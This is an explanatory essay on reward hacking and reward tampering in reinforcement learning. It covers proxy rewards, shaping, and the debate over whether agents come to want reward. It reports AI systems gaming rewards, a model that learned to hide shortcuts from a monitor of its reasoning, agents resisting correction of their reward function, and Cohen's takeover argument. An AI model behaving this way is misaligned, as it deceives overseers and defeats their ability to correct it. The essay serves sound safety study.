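| 0.20 | 2.93 | 19.96 | 0.22 | 2.93 | −1.00 |

When β passes about 0.061, the policy that maximizes the proxy reward changes from the best policy under the true reward to the worst. At β = 0.07, the terminal goal still has more than 50 times the proxy reward of the instrumental goal, but the agent can collect the larger reward only once in 102 steps, while it can collect the smaller one at every step. Capping the reward would not help, because the false reward is far smaller than the true one.

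Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen however slight the conflation is. If M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1. Their proof requires M to be greater than 9/β², which is about 1,840 for β = 0.07, but the failure can begin at much smaller values of M.

The theorem covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever an agent can rarely revisit high-reward states but can easily linger in states with high value but low reward. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the reward counts each short success, and cured patients stop coming, the therapist gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise for ever.

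### Learned rewards

Designers who learn a reward from human comparisons can make this mistake without writing any numbers. The usual method shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. If neither clip reaches the treasure, both have a total reward of 0, and the method assumes that people are indifferent. But people would prefer the clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure. To fit their choices, the learned reward has to be higher on squares near the treasure, although only the treasure matters.

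Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state in which it ends. If each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, and there are enough comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this learned reward leads to the worst policy whenever M is greater than about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

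One remedy is to fit the choices under the more realistic assumption and learn the reward and the value as separate functions. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and their theorem is a reason to worry about small errors.

A 2018 experiment on Atari games by Borja Ibarz and colleagues seems to show the problem in practice. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key that completes the level. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. It could complete the level only once but could stand on the ladder for any length of time. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him. Sometimes it jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a different error, a reward for nearly catching the suspect.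 Conflation explains the agent's behavior on the ladder well, though the formal definition is probably too strict to fit any reward learned in such a game exactly.

### Hints that leave the goal unchanged

Designers have a good reason to reward intermediate steps, because an agent that acts at random may never find a reward that comes only at the end of a long task. But the agent may then learn to collect these intermediate rewards without reaching the goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles without reaching it. In a boat-racing game that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016, the agent got rewards for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle through the same few targets and never completed the lap.

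The cleaning robot's corridor shows how this happens and how to prevent it. There are crumbs one step to the robot's left and a pile of dirt three steps to its right. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.6 for every step to the right. With γ = 0.9, the robot then gets the highest return by stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever, as the second column of returns shows.

| Behaviour | Original reward | With 0.6 per step right | With a potential-based hint |
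|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the crumbs | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Go to the pile | 0.81 | 2.44 | 0.00 |
| Step back and forth | 0.00 | 3.44 | −0.81 |

The bonus fails because a step to the left does not take it back. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, corrects this. With a potential Φ for every state, the hint for a move from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

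Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted hints add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. If the final states have a potential of 0, or the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the hints change every return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

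The last column of the table uses the true values of cells 2, 3 and 4 (0.81, 0.9 and 1) as potentials. Every return falls by 0.81. Each step towards the pile now gives a total reward of 0, a step back from cell 4 to cell 3 gives −0.19, and going to the crumbs gives −0.31. The robot can recognise the right move from the next reward alone.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a hint depends only on the state, the action and the next state but does not have this form, it makes a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still find a hint of another form that is safe there.

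The value function that misleads the agent in the three-state example is harmless when used as a potential. Conflation rewards the agent for being in a promising state, while shaping rewards it only for getting there and penalizes it for going back. With shaping, the agent gains about 18.6 on entering the instrumental goal and 1.2 on moving to the terminal goal, then loses 19.8 on returning to the common state. It gains nothing by staying at the instrumental goal, so each further step there still has a reward of −1.

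The potentials can be inaccurate, but they must be subtracted exactly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* studied a learned reward that measures how much worse each action is than the best one. Errors in such a reward may not cancel when an agent loops back to an earlier state. Marklund and colleagues report that an exact version of this reward leaves the best policies unchanged, but that agents maximising an approximate version did poorly in a set of tasks with definite ends.

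### How accurate a proxy has to be

Shaping preserves the original reward, including its mistakes. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a mistaken reward is still safe to optimise. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. In symbols, there must be no two policies π and π′ for which

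J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is the expected return. An agent could then improve on the proxy from any starting point without making things worse.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy that leaves out some of what matters, or ignores small differences, is almost always hackable. If the agent may choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.

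Suppose a robot divides its day between cleaning, tidying and standing idle. The designer values each minute of cleaning or tidying at 1, while the proxy reward gives 1 for cleaning and 0.99 for tidying. Idleness is worth 0 under both. If the robot gives up 201 minutes of tidying for 200 more minutes of cleaning and one more of idleness, the proxy return rises by 200 − 198.99 = 1.01, but the true return falls by 1. The proxy is therefore hackable, and it would still be hackable if it gave 0.9999 for tidying.

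The general proof uses the fact that a return is a weighted sum: the reward for each action in each state is multiplied by the number of times the agent takes that action there, with later visits discounted, and the results are added up. If two rewards rank any policies differently, some small change in these visits raises one return and lowers the other. An agent that can randomise its actions can make that change because it can adjust its visits very finely.

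A proxy may be impossible to hack when the set of policies is limited. Suppose the robot has to spend the whole day on one activity. Cleaning scores 1 per minute on both the proxy and the true reward, tidying scores 0.99 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, and idleness scores 0 on both. No switch between these activities raises the proxy return while lowering the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable proxies which are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward always exist for finite sets of policies.

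Unhackability is demanding because it forbids every reversal, however small and wherever it occurs. The robot that maximises the flawed proxy cleans all day, which is as good as anything it could do. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, calls the condition too restrictive and proposes another, under which a reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the situations that some reference policy encounters, such as the policy of a language model before reinforcement learning. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) defines such a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. The paper uses this looser standard to prove that its method produces rewards that are not hackable.

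This test gives the right answer on both examples, but a high correlation alone does not show that a proxy is safe to maximise. In the three-state example with β = 0.07, if the reference policy is the one that always moves, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.998, yet maximising the proxy leads to the worst possible policy. The reference policy spends only one step in 102 at the instrumental goal, so the error there hardly affects the correlation. A developer who compared the two rewards on data from a well-behaved agent would probably conclude that the proxy was excellent.

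### How experts write rewards

Published rewards for self-driving cars suggest that specialists often make these mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They included all 13 such papers they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six from respected venues for driving research. For ten of the 19, they tried to reconstruct the whole reward function, usually by corresponding with its designers. They then applied eight checks.

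| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward contains advice on how to drive, with no guarantee that the advice is harmless |
| Preferences | The reward ranks two drives differently from how people agree they should rank |
| Risk | The reward favours risks that people would not accept |
| Loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in a way that the reward encourages |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no effect on the reward |
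| Redundancy | Two parts of the reward measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until agents performed better |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or what ends an episode |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing one of the others is only a warning. On each of the first three, most or all of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined failed.

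The check on risk is to find the point at which two choices earn the same reward on average. Suppose a car gets 1 for each kilometre, −1,000 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Driving with an average of one crash per 1,000 kilometres then earns the same as staying parked. If the designer would never let such a car on the road, the penalty is too small, even if −1,000 looked severe next to 1.

Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded means of driving well, and another two arguably did. Their rewards encouraged cars to keep to the centre of the lane, pass other vehicles, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. These behaviours usually accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that when nobody has written down the true goal, deciding whether a reward describes an end or a means is partly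 a matter of judgement. They generally advise specifying how to measure outcomes instead of how to achieve them, and keeping any hints in a separate function.

The check on trial and error concerns a habit that Knox and colleagues found throughout the field, in which a designer trains an agent, dislikes what it does, changes the reward and trains it again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth and colleagues used computer experiments to show that designers who work this way can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with others. They then observed experts designing rewards for a simple task and found overfitting there too. The experts typically scored each action by how good it was in each situation, although the algorithm would maximise the sum of the scores. In the corridor, a designer who thinks this way might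 score a step towards the pile at 0.6 and a step away from it at 0. Each score seems right on its own, but together they reward the agent for stepping back and forth.

Checking a reward before training would avoid some of this, but it is hard to do well. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also concerns driving, found no comprehensive method for validating rewards other than these eight checks. It points out that nobody can work out by hand every undesired behaviour a reward might encourage in a domain as complex as traffic, so it calls for automatic tests, which could start with software that generates critical driving situations.

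### Penalising what a model admits

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) compares how several kinds of proxy used by developers of language models fail. A reward model trained on human preferences reduces many considerations to one score, and may come to favour a confident tone or neat formatting. A reward from another AI reflects that system's blind spots. A program that checks only the final answer gives a fabricated argument that happens to end correctly the same score as a valid one. In each case, the proxy gives equal scores to some answers that the designer would rate differently.

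A developer might try to close such gaps by penalising shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn the reward without doing the task, but the penalty is also a proxy. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the features of solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

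The penalty was meant to reduce shortcuts, but it reduced how often the model mentioned them. In a comparable run where the process that assigned rewards no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. It is weaker evidence about the shortcuts themselves, which can become more common in training even when nothing penalises the reasoning. At the end of the penalised run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Google gives this run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

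To illustrate the incentive, suppose an honest attempt at a task has an expected reward of 0.5. A shortcut has an expected reward of 0.9, but incurs a penalty of 1 if a monitor detects it. The monitor catches 90% of the shortcuts the model mentions and 10% of those it does not.

| Behaviour | Expected reward before the penalty | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
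| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The penalty makes shortcuts the model mentions the worst choice and leaves silent ones as the best. As with the delivery robot whose supervisor was away, the reward counts unrecorded damage as no damage. A penalty of 5 would reduce the total for silent shortcuts to 0.4 and make honesty the best choice. But if further training taught the model to cut the monitor's success rate from 10% to 5%, the total would rise to 0.65 and silent shortcuts would again be the best choice.

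Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that when breaking a safety rule has a higher expected reward after penalties than following it, training favours AI agents in general treating the rule as an obstacle instead of as evidence of what the designers want. More training can then make an agent less safe, because it gets better at avoiding detection. Baum accepts that a better monitor helps, but thinks that even one failure to catch the agent may be unacceptable. This analysis of incentives shows which behaviour training would reinforce if a model tried it, but experiments are needed to find out how often models try it.

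### When the best reward differs from the goal

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a reward that departs from the designer's goal can be the right choice for an agent with limited abilities. They distinguish the objective reward, which expresses the designer's goal, from the internal reward, which the agent maximises. The optimal reward problem is to choose the internal reward that makes a particular agent score highest on the objective reward.

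In their first experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three short corridors. The objective reward was 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise. The bird could see the worm, but it planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, and reaching a worm could take up to eight. If the worm was too far away, every action looked equally good and the bird moved at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore added an internal reward for recency:

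1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action it has just taken earns 0, and one it has not taken for 20 steps earns 0.95. This encourages the bird to search systematically, although the designer doesn't care about searching.

For each planning depth, Sorg and colleagues simulated birds with many different weights on eating and recency and kept the weights that led to the most worms. The added reward helped most at intermediate depths, where it was sometimes worth as much as planning two steps further ahead. It made no difference to a bird that did not plan at all, since no reward could influence its choices. It also did not help a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead, because the objective reward was already best for that bird. They conjecture more generally that an agent without limits never needs a reward other than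 the designer's goal.

In three further experiments, the bird had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but it misunderstood its surroundings. In one, it couldn't see the worm until they were in the same cell. In another, it couldn't tell apart two positions inside a dark room. In the third, a fan blew it away from the worm in a way that its model of the world could not represent. The table shows the average number of worms eaten per step. The benchmark in the first and third experiments is an agent without the bird's limitation. In the dark-room experiment, it is the best agent that stays out of the room.

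| Environment | Random actions | Objective reward | Best internal reward found | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.00001 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

When the worm was hidden, the bird that maximised exactly what the designer wanted did far worse than one that acted at random. In the dark room, it kept going in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. A bird with the best internal reward, which penalised places where its predictions had been wrong, took the long way round and ate more than six times as many worms. The weights Sorg and colleagues found for the dark room also worked well with the fan, giving 0.0782, so they did not depend on every detail of one environment.

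A fifth experiment used a standard task in which an agent swings a jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The objective reward was −1 for each step. The experiment varied the resolution at which the agent perceived the arm's position. At all but the coarsest resolution, the agent learned faster when it was rewarded for the height of the tip.

All these successful rewards give the agent credit for means to the goal, which Knox and colleagues advise against. They worked because Sorg and colleagues could measure the true goal in simulation and used it to choose the weights. A designer who cannot measure the true goal cannot check the weights this way. The method is also trial and error, and it deliberately fits the reward to one agent, so the result may be wrong for another.

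The corridor shows how wrong the reward can be. The table gives the true return, without any hints, for a robot that looks only one step ahead and for one that plans perfectly.

| Reward the robot maximises | One step ahead | Perfect planning |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's goal | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| The goal plus 0.6 per step right | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| The goal plus a potential-based hint | 0.81 | 0.81 |

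Without a hint, the short-sighted robot takes the crumbs, because they are the only reward it can foresee. The bonus of 0.6 outweighs the crumbs and leads it to the pile, so this reward is excellent for that robot. If the designer later installs a better planner and keeps the same reward, the robot steps back and forth forever and cleans nothing. The potential-based hint works for both robots, but the designer had to know the true value of every cell to write it.

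## Whether an agent comes to want its reward

The robots in the corridor pursued whatever reward they were given because they planned each step to get it. A neural network trained on the same reward might pursue it too, or might pursue something correlated with it, such as dirt. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without feeling anything or explicitly representing reward.

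### Agents that plan for reward

AIXI meets the definition by construction, because Hutter designed it to maximise a sum of future rewards that contains no term for whatever the rewards were meant to indicate. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) sees this as a flaw in reinforcement learning generally. He argues that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and people have other goals. A designer can reward an agent when the floor is clean, but a clean floor is then only a means to the agent's goal. A highly intelligent agent that found an easier means would use it, so its actions would often conflict with people's goals.

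Suppose the cleaning robot could open its casing and wire its reward input to read 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, doing this gives a return of 10, compared with 0.81 for going to the pile of dirt. If 1 is the largest reward allowed, raising the reward for cleaning can at best make the two returns equal.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call such interference reward tampering. The boat that circled through the same targets gamed its reward but didn't tamper with it, because it left the scoring program alone. An agent can tamper with the reward function by changing the program that computes reward or by influencing the feedback used to train it. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set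 its own score. An agent can also leave the program intact and give it false information, as the house robot did when it short-circuited its sensor in the shower.

In their terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper if it can tamper and doing so would increase the reward it observes. Dewey's argument addresses the second condition. Establishing whether an agent would discover how to tamper and find it worth the effort requires a further argument.

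### From a magic box to a takeover

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne gave such an argument in a 2022 article, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen explains it in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. His example is a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the screen, and a computer passes the number to an agent as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect this number.

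Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera records. The agent can test this by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper. It can then get the most reward by controlling what the camera records for as long as possible and preventing interference, which could mean taking control of the world's resources.

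The box measures exactly what people want, so a badly written reward is not the cause of this failure. The table lists the argument's six premises, with exceptions that Cohen recognises in the interview and in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

| Premise | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of reward, at least as well as people do | A narrow system that does one task well without working out what earns reward |
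| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent that assumes the worst about anything new, or one that stays close to human behaviour |
| It is not heavily biased against the camera hypothesis from the start | A program that has only ever seen chess boards |
| It can test the hypotheses cheaply | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards, or has stopped learning |
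| With enough possible actions, it can probably take control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, which cares only about reward received before the door opens |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people in a contest for resources | An agent no more capable than people |

The agent's initial bias and its horizon jointly determine whether it will run the test. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step by improving the world, and could earn 1 per step by controlling the camera if the camera hypothesis is right. The test takes one step, which costs 0.6 in lost work. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis probability p, testing is worthwhile when

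0.4p × (number of steps remaining) > 0.6

An agent like AIXI halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. The table shows how far ahead the agent must care about reward for the test to be worthwhile.

| Extra bits for the camera hypothesis | Probability p | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1,500 |
| 20 | About 1 in a million | About 1.6 million |
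| 1,000 | About 1 in 10³⁰¹ | About 1.6 × 10³⁰¹ |

A chess program can explain its games without describing the Earth or a computer. It would have to describe both to consider that its reward came from a computer on Earth, so no realistic horizon would justify testing that possibility. An agent that works in the real world already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, so Cohen expects the extra description to be short. Discounting can also prevent the test. With γ = 0.9, all later steps together count as much as nine undiscounted ones, so the agent would test only if p were above about 17%.

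One of the podcast's hosts asks whether developers could hold up the paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that this message would also have to reach the agent through some physical signal, so a slightly longer hypothesis would still fit the evidence, namely that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the "doesn't count" button. He thinks it is worth studying whether developers could lengthen the camera hypothesis enough in this way. He is more pessimistic about using other reward maximisers as guards, because a more capable agent could offer them maximum reward for staying quiet.

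Cohen thinks that an agent unable to overpower people would avoid any tampering they could see, because they would switch it off. If he is right, a sophisticated agent will behave well until it is capable enough to overpower them, which makes his conclusion hard to test on weaker systems. But each premise can be examined separately, and Turner's supporters dispute the premise that a capable agent will try to work out where its reward comes from.

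### Giving a planner something else to maximise

A designer could keep the planner and change what it plans for. Everitt and colleagues use a grid in which an agent pushes stones around, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The grid has one diamond and three rocks. The table lists three plans the agent might have and scores the result of each in three ways.

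| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Present reward function, applied to what the camera would show | Present reward function, applied to the predicted state of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the diamond into the goal area | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reprogram the reward so that rocks count as +1, then push in all four stones | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Show the camera a picture of ten diamonds | 10 | 10 | 0 |

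An agent that judges every plan by its present reward function has no reason to reprogram that function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function, and credit the idea to earlier work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, Dewey and others. They analyse it with causal diagrams, in which an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a causal path from the agent's actions to what the agent maximises. If the present reward function scores every future state, the future reward function is not on any such path.

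The camera is still on the path, so the picture of ten diamonds remains the best plan in the middle column. A utility function over the agent's observations, which Dewey considered as a replacement for reward, has the same weakness. In an extreme case from Cohen's essay, every observation includes the reward as an extra entry, and a utility function that returns this entry turns the agent back into an ordinary reward maximiser.

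The last column follows Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world. Hibbard was responding to the delusion box, an imaginary device described by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that lets an agent choose what it observes. A picture of diamonds adds no diamonds to the model, provided the model represents it as a picture. Everitt and colleagues combine this kind of protection with current-RF optimisation, so that neither form of tampering is an instrumental goal. Cohen objects that their protection against false input requires the agent to know its environment, and nobody can write down a correct model of the real world. An agent could learn its model, but the designer would then need to identify which part stands for diamonds.

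Judging plans by the present reward function also gives an agent a reason to resist correction. Suppose the designers plan to change the function tomorrow so that it rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The agent foresees that it would then push in the three rocks, which scores −3 under today's function, whereas blocking the change and pushing in the diamond scores 1. Everitt and colleagues count blocking an update as tampering. If the agent plans as though it will always follow today's function, it has no reason to block the change, but it then fails to prepare for it.

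Dewey's own solution is a value learner, an agent that maximises a utility function it does not yet know. The designer supplies a set of possible utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about which is right. The agent values a history h at

the sum, over possible utility functions U, of P(U | h) × U(h)

Suppose a robot's owner is equally likely to want a cheese sandwich, which would be worth 1, or a ham sandwich, which would be worth 0.6 because the ham is old. The wrong sandwich is worth 0. Making cheese without asking has an expected value of 0.5, while asking first has one of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The robot could also pressure the owner into saying "cheese". This plan is worth 1 if the evidence rule counts the answer regardless of what prompted it, but only 0.5 if the rule ignores answers given under pressure.

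*value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that such an agent must judge an action by the utility function it will have afterwards. This seems to give the agent a reason to tamper, but the post argues that it cannot do so in the traditional sense, because the update is an abstract rule, not a physical part it could rewire. The sandwich example shows that the rule must still be correct. Under Bayes' rule, the average probability of "cheese" after a question must equal the probability before it, which is 0.5. A plan that is certain to raise that probability to 1 is therefore a sign that the rule wrongly counts the robot's influence as evidence.

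### How reward changes a trained network

Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which do not build in any planning for reward. The network has adjustable weights, written θ, that determine the probability π(a) of each action a. For a single choice, the expected return is

J = the sum, over actions, of π(a)G(a)

where G(a) is the return from action a. Training moves the weights in the direction that raises J fastest, called the gradient and written ∇J. The returns do not depend on the weights, so

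∇J = the sum, over actions, of G(a)∇π(a)

Calculating this directly would require the return from every action. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), so we can replace ∇π(a) with π(a)∇log π(a):

∇J = the sum, over actions, of π(a)G(a)∇log π(a) = E[G ∇log π]

This is an average over the agent's actions, so a program can estimate it by letting the agent act and recording the returns. In a longer episode, the probability of the whole sequence is a product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. Each action then has its own term, where G needs to include only the rewards after that action, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

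For example, suppose the corridor robot makes a single choice between going right to the pile, for a return of 0.81, and going left to the crumbs, for 0.5. One weight θ sets the probability of going right, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, both directions are equally likely, and ∇log π is 1 − p = 0.5 for going right and −p = −0.5 for going left. The table shows one update with a learning rate of 1.

| | If the robot goes right | If it goes left | Average |
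|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.655 |
| Change in θ | +0.405 | −0.25 | +0.0775 |
| New probability of going right | 0.60 | 0.44 | |
| Change in θ after subtracting 0.655 from the return | +0.0775 | +0.0775 | +0.0775 |

The return only scales the change to the network, while ∇log π determines its direction, so doubling the return has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The network does not need to receive the number 0.81 as an input. A positive return also reinforces the worse action when the robot tries it, and going right becomes more likely only on average, because its return is larger.

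Subtracting the average return, 0.655, makes both updates favour going right without changing their average. A number b subtracted in this way is called a baseline. It has no effect on the expected update because the probabilities always add up to 1:

E[b∇log π] = b × the sum of ∇π(a) = b × ∇(the sum of π(a)) = b × ∇1 = 0

The baseline may depend on the situation but not on the agent's action. Unlike a constant subtracted from the reward at every step, it does not change which behaviour training favours on average.

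GRPO, an algorithm widely used for language models, generates a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. If two of eight answers score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get a multiplier of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Including each answer's own reward in the average shrinks the expected update by an eighth but does not change its direction. If all eight answers get the same reward, whether 1 or 0, every multiplier is 0 and the weights do not change, even if one answer came from a wish to help and another from a wish to please the grader.

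An action that the agent never tries adds no term to the update. Suppose that seizing the reward button would bring a return of 1,000, but the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of trying it in each episode. Over a million episodes, the chance that the agent ever tries it is about 0.1%. If it never does, the 1,000 has no effect on the weights. The probability of seizing the button can still change, because actions share weights and because an action that scores below the baseline loses probability to others, but these changes do not depend on the return from the button.

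### Turner's argument

Turner's argument concerns training of this kind and has four main steps:

- Reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. It does not automatically create thoughts about reward.
- The easiest changes build on computations the network already has. If a robot gets a reward for putting away rubbish, those computations are probably about rubbish and bins.
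- By the time the robot understands how its reward works, it has goals that concern rubbish. It can foresee that seizing the reward button would train it to press the button instead, so those goals give it a reason not to.
- A real agent does not try everything, so nothing forces it to discover and learn to repeat the most rewarding action.

He concludes that deep reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents whose primary goal is reward, although they may have weaker secondary desires for it.

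The last step explains why the theorems about optimal policies do not settle whether an agent comes to want its reward. Turner observes that if a drug on the other side of the world had an enormous reward, value iteration would eventually pass that value back to the agent's current state, and the agent would go to get it. That guarantee depends on an exhaustive calculation, and an agent that had to learn the value of every action by trying it in the real world would soon destroy itself.

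Turner argues that a thought must occur before training can reinforce it, so someone who predicts a particular motive needs to explain why the thought behind it would occur. Someone who expects early training to reinforce thoughts such as "putting away rubbish will bring reward" might equally suppose, he says, that an agent in a room with blue walls thinks "putting away rubbish will make the wall blue" and comes to want blue walls.

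The third step is less secure. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope remarks in a footnote that an agent that wants to put away rubbish might still seize the button to stop anyone changing its goals. Turner and Pope would not count this as wanting reward, but it would still be tampering. The agent could also press the button by accident early in training, before it understands the consequences. Turner accepts that this would reinforce pressing it and advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects.

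### Learning to plan for reward

Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to find out what earns reward while it is acting. Suppose an agent plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first attempts at each game to work out what raises the score, then apply that in the rest. Cohen considers this deliberate reward optimisation, whatever the agent's deeper reasons are. He expects an agent that learns this strategy in training to consider it in other settings too.

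The example shows that policy-gradient training can produce an agent that plans for a score, but not that the agent wants the training signal for its own sake. A person who wants to win a game studies the scoring but may have no interest in a score obtained by editing the program. The example also assumes that the agent sees its score during play, but a language model often does not see its score during training. Cohen replies in Hear This Idea that an agent that cannot see its rewards while in use will be less useful for some tasks, which gives developers a reason to show them.

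Cohen and Turner also disagree about what can be learned from the human case. Turner thinks people learn their values by reinforcement, yet most would not choose to have their brains' reward circuits stimulated directly. Cohen objects that people have many innate desires, such as sexual attraction, so their behaviour is weak evidence about an agent shaped by reward alone. This objection weakens Turner's analogy but does not affect his claim about what a policy-gradient update does.

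In December 2025, Turner withdrew part of his 2022 argument. He had reasoned that an agent could not come to seek reward as a primary goal, because early in training it would not know what reward was, but he was imagining a robot that began with no knowledge. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward when reinforcement learning starts, so thoughts about reward may occur from the beginning, and training could then strengthen them. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022.

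Turner still defended the main thesis. Many readers had taken reports of reward hacking in language models as evidence against it, and he replied that this confuses two kinds of behaviour. A model that passes tests by writing the expected answers into its program has found an unintended solution to the task, whereas a reward optimiser would look for whatever maximises the reward signal itself. The same action can come from either motive, and even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may mean several things. He therefore calls for tests of motives and rejects the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition.

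### Selection and motives that score well

Another reply to Turner is that if training favours policies with high rewards, it should favour any motive that reliably produces them, and wanting reward is an obvious candidate. This reply does not depend on what a network thinks early in training. Turner answers that training which selects for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, an agent that wants red objects scores as well as one that wants reward. He adds that evolution selected people for the number of their surviving descendants without making this their main aim. Cohen thinks evolution is a poor comparison because it is slow and can test a trait only in organisms that actually live, whereas a learning program can use a model of the world to test a policy in situations that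 have not yet occurred.

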